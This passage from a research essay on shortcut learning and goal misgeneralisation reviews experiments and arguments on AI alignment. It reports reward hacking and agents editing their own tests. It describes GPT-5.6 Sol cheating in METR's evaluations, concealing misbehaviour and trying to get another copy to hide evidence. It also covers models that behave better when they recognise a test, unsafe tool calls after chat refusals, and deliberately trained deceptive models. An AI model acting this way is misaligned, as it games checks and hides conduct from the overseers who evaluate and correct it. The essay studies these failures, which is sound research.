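In linear models, Moya and colleagues found that ties shrank the shortcut's weight about as much as the theory predicted. They also tested ties on a small neural network whose inputs mixed the intended and shortcut features together. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy when the correlation was reversed stayed at about 25% as the data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, that accuracy reached about 70%. This was a severe test because one of the shortcuts apparently tracked quality with much less noise than the intended features did, so following it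 was accurate in training, as following colour was for the coloured digits.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and several other irrelevant attributes were correlated with quality in training.

| Irrelevant attributes in the test | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
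|---|---|---|
| Correlated as in training | 92.25% | 92.40% |
| Randomised | 74.00% | 82.85% |
| Reversed | 64.20% | 86.70% |

Accuracy in the reversed test rose to only 77% when the ties contrasted the irrelevant attributes less strongly, so training on more pairs doesn't fully explain the benefit.

The model trained with ties did better in the reversed test than in the randomised one. The design of the hotels may explain this. In the reversed test, the irrelevant attributes were an exact function of quality, so they were very misleading only when one hotel was much better than the other. A model that gave quality somewhat more weight could still get these pairs right. In the randomised test, two hotels of nearly equal quality could differ greatly in lobby size, so even a modest weight on lobby size could decide the answer. Reversal is therefore not always the harder test, and a score of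 86.70% doesn't show that the model had stopped using the irrelevant attributes. There was also no restricted model to show how accurate Llama could have been without them.

Ties vary in how much they help. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, show that a tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the replies. Some ties increase reliance on shortcuts, because training adjusts several weights at once. Their simplest selection rule is to use the ties where the model most strongly prefers one reply. On a similar hotel task, with 500 ties and reversed correlations, accuracy was 92.1% with this rule and 74.6% with ties picked at random. In another task, the safer of two replies usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 59.3% with random ties and 68.4% with selected ones, which still left almost a third of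 the answers wrong.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) leave the training examples unchanged but instruct the model to show the unwanted trait. They then remove the instruction for testing. This is roughly the reverse of naming the intended feature in the prompt.

Their toy experiment resembles the star-and-moon table, except that the two features are in the model's answers instead of its inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Nothing in the data indicated which trait the designers wanted, and the model learned both, even for prompts unrelated to maths.

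When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never answered in Spanish once the instruction was gone, but it still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn to use capitals less well, although this didn't happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

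In a second dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish examples produced a model that reliably answered in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Instructions that didn't describe the trait had little effect, which supports this explanation. The designers therefore need to know, at least in broad terms, what they want to prevent.

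The method may also leave the trait available under other prompts. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. But the test-time prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out the broad misalignment, even though it didn't ask for malice and hadn't appeared in training. Testing the model only with its default prompt would have missed this.

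### Separating the label from the shortcut inside a network

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to change the model's internal representation. Singh trained two probes on the model's activations, one for the right answer and one for the shortcut. Each probe picks out a direction, and fine-tuning penalised overlap between the two directions.

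In one experiment, 99% of the training examples were film reviews with a planted shortcut, capital letters for negative reviews and lower case for positive ones. The penalty raised accuracy on unaltered reviews by 10 percentage points, to 79.6% for a small Llama model and 71.2% for a small Gemma model. In a second task, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, the models relied on a more natural shortcut, the number of words the sentences shared. The penalty raised accuracy on this task by 10 points too, to 90.2% for Llama and 91.3% for Gemma.

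The penalty failed when the shortcut was a label, "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", at the start of each review, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points in both models. The probes could easily detect the label, but its direction barely overlapped with the direction of the right answer, so there was almost nothing to penalise. Singh concludes that a shortcut like this does less harm. But Llama's accuracy was 14 points lower on reviews without the label than on reviews with it, so a small overlap doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the shortcut.

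These results are weak evidence. Singh doesn't explain why all four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2. The main results use one random seed, and the plots that are supposed to show other seeds are labelled "illustrative".

Singh also tried a method that needs no information about the shortcut. It trains a model, finds the training examples that the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. With the capital-letter shortcut, the first Llama model got only 7 of 10,000 examples wrong, so the second round had almost no examples to give more weight to.

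### What a closed gap establishes

A closed gap shows, at most, that a particular shortcut no longer controls the model's answers under a particular shift. Even that conclusion requires comparing the model with a restricted model, because a model that guesses also has no gap, and neither does one whose training accuracy has fallen to match its poor deployment accuracy. Deployment accuracy close to the restricted model's, both overall and on conflict examples, is better evidence.

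The shortcut may still have weight. In the simplified case, Moya and colleagues show that, if the intended feature's average difference stays the same, the shift changes the average log-probability of choosing the better reply by about

(β/2) × (shortcut's weight) × (change in the shortcut's average difference between winner and loser).

If winners are still longer by the same average amount, this is zero no matter how large the weight is. A model can therefore look sound under a mild shift but not under a stronger one.

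The model may also have come to rely more on another shortcut. Suppose the winning replies in the example also tend to have more formatting, which follows the same statistics as length but is independent of it. Without ties, length and formatting each get a weight of 0.153. Adding one tied pair for each ordinary pair, with the tied replies differing only in length, reduces the weight on length to 0.063 but raises the weight on formatting to 0.162. A test that changed only the length of the replies would show a clear improvement.

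A stronger test would use shortcuts and shifts that played no part in designing the remedy. Researchers would settle on a training method first, then test it on shortcuts that someone else had chosen. They would randomise each shortcut as well as reverse it, and vary the prompts and random seeds. The hotel and emoji experiments do not meet this standard, because the researchers constructed ties using the same attributes that they changed in the test. Neither do the experiments in which agents trained with random coins in 2% of levels or on levels chosen for high regret, because the training included the kind of level used in the test.

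### Why passing the stronger test would not settle the objective

Suppose a language model passes every such test. It ignores length, formatting and emojis, and prefers whichever reply the annotators consider better. It may have learned to value good replies, or to value whatever the annotators would approve of. As with the engineer who labelled code, these objectives differ only where the annotators are wrong. Testing the model on tied replies can't show which objective it learned, because the annotators decide which replies are tied.

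Researchers can sometimes separate these two objectives, for instance with questions whose answers they know but the annotators get wrong. Other objectives would still agree with the intended one on all of these questions, and no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative.

Passing many varied tests is still evidence. A model whose objective made it fail in 5% of the shifts it might meet would have less than a 5% chance of passing all of 60 tests drawn at random from those shifts. But researchers can test only shifts that they have thought of and can create safely, so their tests aren't a random sample. For example, they can't safely give a system real power to disable its own oversight.

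## How far do results from toy setups carry over to real systems?

The simplest shortcut experiments make six assumptions that don't hold for large language models. Dropping an assumption sometimes makes the danger look greater and sometimes smaller.

| Assumption in the toy experiment | What replaces it in a large model | How the toy result misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers know the shortcut and can remove it | Most shortcuts are unknown, and many overlap with useful information | Understates the danger, because real harm is harder to detect |
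| There is one shortcut | There are many | Overstates the danger if they fail separately, understates it if they fail together |
| Researchers choose the shift | Users and events determine it | Overstates the danger of ordinary use, understates that of unforeseen situations |
| Training starts from scratch | The model has already learned from a vast amount of text | Can mislead either way |
| The output is a label | The output is a series of actions | Understates the danger |
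| The model can't tell a test from real use | It sometimes can | Mostly understates the danger |

### Many shortcuts, most of them unknown

To train a restricted model, researchers need to know what to remove and be able to remove it. Turning coloured digits grey is easy, but removing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, from a chatbot's training data is much harder. People may rate agreeable answers too highly, but agreeing is correct when the user is right, so deleting every agreeable answer would delete many good ones. Similarly, removing the information that identified a dataset made the malicious-prompt classifiers worse at detecting some attacks.

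Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey reward hacking (also called specification gaming), in which language models exploit their training rewards. Some models pad their answers or flatter the user. Others produce reasoning that looks sound but isn't how they got the answer, or exploit the blind spots of the AI judge that scores them. Agents can also rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass. Of these behaviours, only padding and flattery closely resemble the shortcut features in the toy experiments, because they tend to accompany good ratings. The others mainly exploit loopholes in the scoring. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation as a closely related term, but the remedies differ, because a better reward fixes only the loopholes.

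A model with many shortcuts can be more reliable than a model with one. Suppose a classifier decides by majority vote, with two votes for the intended feature, which is always right, and one vote for each of five shortcuts. If each shortcut is wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, the classifier is wrong only when at least four shortcuts are, which happens on about one input in 2,200. If a single shortcut with the same error rate had all five votes, the classifier would be wrong on one input in ten.

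But if something in deployment reverses every shortcut at once, so that each is wrong on 90% of inputs, the classifier with five shortcuts is wrong about 92% of the time and the classifier with one is wrong 90% of the time. Shortcuts could easily fail together, because a new hospital may have different scanners, markings and patients. Testing the shortcuts one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the classifier with five would still be right more than 99% of the time with any single shortcut reversed.

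### Shifts that nobody chose

Ordinary use seldom reverses a shortcut as neatly as the coloured-digit test did, but it can break correlations that no researcher thought to test.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose testing models on requirements that played no part in training, as well as on new examples. For instance, a self-driving model that learns to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting routine driving more accurately, even while it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. They would therefore write down many separate requirements, each with its own situations, measure of loss and maximum acceptable loss, so that doing better than one requirement demands can't make up for failing another.

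Their *mis-alignment gap* is the average violation across all requirements minus the average violation across those used in training. They measure each violation by squaring the amount by which the loss exceeds the acceptable level. If losses lie between 0 and 1, their simplest method estimates the gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using

*N* = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² new requirements and *k* = 1/ε examples of each, both rounded up.

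It also tests *N* requirements drawn from the training set, again with *k* new examples each. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples in total. A model that failed 5% of all requirements as badly as possible would have an average violation of 0.05, below the 0.1 margin. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive a second method, for which the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³.

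The guarantee also assumes that the new requirements are a random sample of all the requirements that matter, but nobody has a list of these to sample from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions is an open problem. They also note that a small gap is not enough by itself, since a model could violate the training requirements as badly as the new ones.

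### Do benchmarks test for shortcuts at all?

In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Across many models and datasets, the models that did better on new examples from the training distribution also did better on a different distribution, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If shortcuts were a serious problem in practice, one might instead expect high training accuracy to be a poor guide to deployment accuracy.

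Critics argued in 2025 that benchmarks showing this pattern are misspecified. A calculation with Li's numbers illustrates how a benchmark can fail to penalise shortcuts. The intended feature is right 77.5% of the time everywhere, and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training. Suppose three models each follow the shortcut on a different share of inputs, chosen at random, and the intended feature on the rest.

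| Share of inputs on which the model follows the shortcut | Training accuracy | Deployment accuracy, shortcut weakened | Deployment accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 83.8% | 81.3% | 56.3% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 35.0% |

When the shortcut is only weakened in deployment, models that score higher in training also score higher in deployment, and the model that relies most on the shortcut scores highest in both. A benchmark like this rewards shortcut use. If the shortcut is reversed instead, higher training scores go with lower deployment scores.

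Models that do better in training can also do better in deployment even when a shortcut greatly lowers their deployment accuracy. Suppose that two models follow a shortcut on half of inputs and use the intended feature on the rest, with 60% accuracy for one model and 77.5% for the other. The shortcut reverses in deployment, so their accuracies fall from 75% and 83.8% in training to 47.5% and 56.3%. The second model is better in both settings, but the two models' deployment accuracies are 12.5 and 21.3 percentage points lower than if they had used only the intended feature. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, can therefore help developers choose between models, but it doesn't show that the models have learned what their designers intended.

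This makes another well-known result hard to interpret. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training algorithms on seven datasets, each with data from several sources. When carefully implemented, ordinary training did as well as the best methods designed to cope with new sources. Those methods may not remove shortcuts, or the datasets may not penalise shortcuts enough to reveal a difference. The paper also argues that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. That choice matters for shortcuts, since the learning rate and weight decay had a large effect on CelebA.

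Adding more test or training environments doesn't help much if they all preserve the shortcut. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) used coloured digits in three environments, where the correlation between colour and label was +90%, +80% and −90%. Standard methods did well in the first two and badly in the third, where the correlation was reversed. Adding an environment with a correlation of +70% still left the worst accuracy far below the typical accuracy. Adding one with a correlation of −80% narrowed that gap considerably.

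### What pretraining changes

The networks that learned colour or position started from random weights. A large language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, so it can already represent many features before anyone trains it for a particular task. If the intended feature is among them, the model may learn to use it with little further training.

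In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give an encouraging example. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. The English examples fitted both "follow instructions" and "follow instructions in English", and the model learned the broader rule. They suggest that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent. In the tests of paired features, harmfulness and the other safety-related features also became stronger in the 27-billion-parameter model. To this extent, experiments on untrained networks exaggerate the problem.

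Pretraining doesn't remove the tendency to rely on shortcuts, though. The Llama model that came to rely on hints was pretrained, and it could have learned to answer the questions without them.

Pretraining can also make an unintended rule easier to learn. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann cite experiments in which the prompt contained examples with consistently false labels. Smaller language models commonly ignored the labels, but larger ones picked up the pattern and produced more falsehoods. A small model may be unable to learn where "say what the labeller would say" differs from "say what is true". A more capable model can learn either rule, so being able to work out what its designers want doesn't guarantee that it will do it. If the labels are sometimes wrong, it can become better at giving answers the labeller approves of while becoming less truthful.

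### From answers to actions

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but they increasingly use the same models as agents that can run code, send messages or control other software. If the safety training consists of conversations, the rules "avoid causing harm" and "refuse harmful requests in conversations" fit it equally well, but they can lead to different behaviour when the model has tools.

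In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses to train its real products. After safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but less well in agentic tasks. Testing only on chats would have made the safety training look more effective than it was. The setup is much closer to real systems than a maze is, but the result combines a failure of generalisation with specification gaming.

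Other researchers have found a similar difference between words and actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five language models with 2,304 prompts and found that they refused unsafe requests in text but still made the corresponding tool calls. In some cases, they made the tool call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals don't always carry over to robot control either. That evidence is weaker because the study used only one wording for each task, the groups were small, and a language model judged the simulation results.

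In one respect, these results resemble the case of a network that has information about the intended feature but doesn't use it. Language models have an internal signal that tends to accompany refusals. In four of the five models in *Behavior Beyond Text*, this signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) also found internal differences between how a model processes chat and agent formats. A direction in the model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the separation was worse when the requests were in an agent's format.

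But a weak signal can't be the whole explanation. *Behavior Beyond Text* restored the signal, and this prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five models. When it did prevent an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all instead of a safe one. Something else about having tools seems to make unsafe behaviour more likely.

Safe behaviour may also be harder to learn than the goals in toy experiments. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate one that did the same tasks but ignored safety. Imitating either teacher was about equally easy on the training tasks, but imitating the safe one was considerably harder on new tasks. The difficulty of doing a new task at all therefore can't explain the whole problem.

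The proposed explanation is that safe behaviour depends on the task in a complicated way. In CoinRun, reaching the coin is the right goal in every level, so an agent can learn it even if only a small share of training levels have the coin in an unusual place. Safety has no equally simple rule. An agent that is deleting files may need to check for a backup, while one that is sending money may need to confirm who will receive it. Safety training on some tasks may therefore teach an agent little about others, and the small shares of conflict examples that were enough in games could make people too optimistic about real systems.

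### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

Agents can also change the evidence people use to judge them. A digit classifier can't recolour its images, but a coding agent may be able to read or edit the tests for its own code. This makes it hard to tell even how capable the agent is.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt to do better as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected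 answer.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which probably underestimates the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. That figure could still be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the remaining attempts aren't a fair sample.

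Shortcut experiments compare a full model with a restricted one, but METR had only the full model. A closer equivalent to the restricted model would be the same model on the same tasks with every exploit blocked, but METR would have to find all the exploits first. METR also thinks prompts and exact task wording can affect how often models cheat, so the observed rate isn't a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol.

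### Models that can recognise a test

A toy agent can't detect that someone has moved the coin to test it. If a language model can detect tests, however, the signs of a test can act as a shortcut feature. The model might learn to behave well whenever those signs are present, and ordinary tests would never reveal this because they all contain the signs.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports an early example of a related ability. GPT-4 correctly judged every time whether news articles could have been in its pretraining data. Even without explicit dates, it could use other clues in the text. This shows only that GPT-4 could recognise articles too new for its pretraining, which is easier than distinguishing a realistic test from real use. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that models took covert actions less often when they were aware of being evaluated.

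Tests can become much less informative if a model can recognise them, even imperfectly. A model that fails in 5% of situations has less than a 5% chance of passing 60 random tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, its chance rises to 74%. More tests of the same kind help only to the extent that the model fails to recognise them.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* acknowledges that knowing about the evaluation would make models refuse more often, so its robots might refuse less often outside the experiment. But this knowledge could also make a model behave worse in an evaluation than in real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and some of the model's cheating may have depended on features of that environment which customers' projects lack.

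METR draws a more reassuring conclusion from the cheating. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. Because these problems were fairly obvious and OpenAI had found and reported them, METR thinks it would probably also have detected more serious ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A fall in observed misbehaviour would be reassuring only if developers could show that they hadn't trained the model to hide it.

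### Do shortcuts make misaligned goals likely?

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann treat accidental correlations with reward as one of three routes to misaligned goals. The other two are consistently wrong rewards and a fixation on the mechanism that delivers the reward. They expect that, other things being equal, an agent is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Training on more varied tasks would break many accidental correlations, but some could remain. For example, many real tasks require resources, so training could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself.

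The keys-and-chests agent, which kept collecting keys it no longer needed, is a small-scale example of this. But it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which suggests a simple attraction to keys more than a plan to accumulate resources. The experiment shows that a useful step can become something like a goal, but not that the goal will extend to every kind of resource.

Another argument for expecting misaligned goals is based on counting the goals that could lead to *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned in order to pursue some other goal later. Far more goals could motivate an AI system to scheme than would make it behave well without scheming, and a schemer would do well in training whatever its goal was. Without a reason to think that training favours the non-scheming goals, the argument goes, schemers are more likely.

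Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond to the counting argument with a parallel one that leads to a false conclusion. They describe a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers, and the number of functions that fit the 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers for most of the other pairs. The same reasoning implies that the network can't add new numbers, but such networks do generalise.

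Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to get the training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones, which shows that neural networks can learn bad solutions. Ordinary training finds good solutions even though bad ones are nearby, so it doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the training data. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

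Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that they should count the programs that compute a function, not the functions themselves. Suppose every program is 100 bits long. If a rule for addition takes 20 bits, the other 80 can have any values, so 2⁸⁰ programs add correctly. If a table of the training answers takes 60 bits, only 40 are left to determine the other answers, so 2⁴⁰ programs memorise. The memorising programs may compute far more functions, but a program picked at random from the two groups is about a trillion times as likely to add as to memorise.

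The program-counting argument therefore predicts that networks will generalise, and the addition example doesn't refute it. Whether it also predicts misaligned goals depends on how many bits are needed to specify each goal. Hubinger acknowledged having no airtight mathematical proof that deception was likely in neural networks. Belrose doubted that reasoning about abstract programs tells us much about neural networks.

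*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a well-known paradox in geometry. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle, and a random chord of that circle (a straight line between two points on it). The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The problem has no single right answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. Similarly, the proportion of goals that are misaligned depends on how one divides up the possible goals.

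The pictures of stars and moons have the same problem. Four rules based on shape and position fit the training data. If all four are equally likely, the network has a 25% chance of learning to go by shape. Adding size as a third feature raises the number of rules to 64 and lowers the chance to 1.6%. But if the network is instead equally likely to follow each feature, the chance is 50% with two features and 33% with three. None of these figures takes into account how the network learns.

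### What the experiments can add

Shortcut experiments measure which rules or goals training favours, so researchers don't have to assume that all of them are equally likely. Some of the results support Belrose and Pope's view that training has strong and regular biases. When each feature was assigned a single strength, those strengths correctly predicted which of two features a language model would follow more than 90% of the time. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay also cited CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in a small share of levels largely corrected the agent's behaviour. Many strange rules would still have fitted those levels, but the agent didn't learn them.

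The same experiments are evidence against a stronger claim in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that deep learning favours networks that "generalize the way humans want". Networks often favoured whichever feature was easiest to extract, and truthfulness and harmlessness were among the weakest features in the smaller language model. Consistent biases make behaviour easier to predict, but they help with alignment only if they happen to favour the intended goal or designers can use them.

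Belrose and Pope also cite accuracy on the line as evidence that networks generalise well, but the calculation with Li's numbers shows that we can't tell from a rising line whether a network is using a shortcut.

Another reason they give to doubt that scheming will arise is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. The film-review experiment shows that this tendency can be overcome, because swapping two nonsense words was enough to change the model's answer. But the training data rewarded that sensitivity directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would develop a similar sensitivity without such a reward.

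This disagreement rests on another about what goals are. Belrose and Pope think that goals are a way of describing patterns of behaviour, and that a system is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice" if it behaves well in all the situations it is likely to encounter. Shortcut experiments are compatible with this view, and a collection of habits is often enough to explain their results. But they also show why it matters which situations count as likely. The agent that ran past the coin had behaved well in all the situations that were likely in training, and it failed when those situations changed.

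None of these experiments can establish how likely scheming is. The CoinRun agent was not aware that it was in training, so it could not have behaved well to avoid correction. A commenter on the essay similarly said that scheming is far beyond what such agents can do. A capable schemer would also try to behave well in any test it recognised, including a shortcut experiment.

Hubinger pointed to more direct evidence from language models that he and his colleagues had deliberately trained to behave deceptively. Further training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics replied that this was weak evidence about whether deception would arise by itself, because the researchers had trained the models to deceive. In the shortcut experiments on agents, the unintended behaviour did arise by itself, but the agents did not try to hide it.
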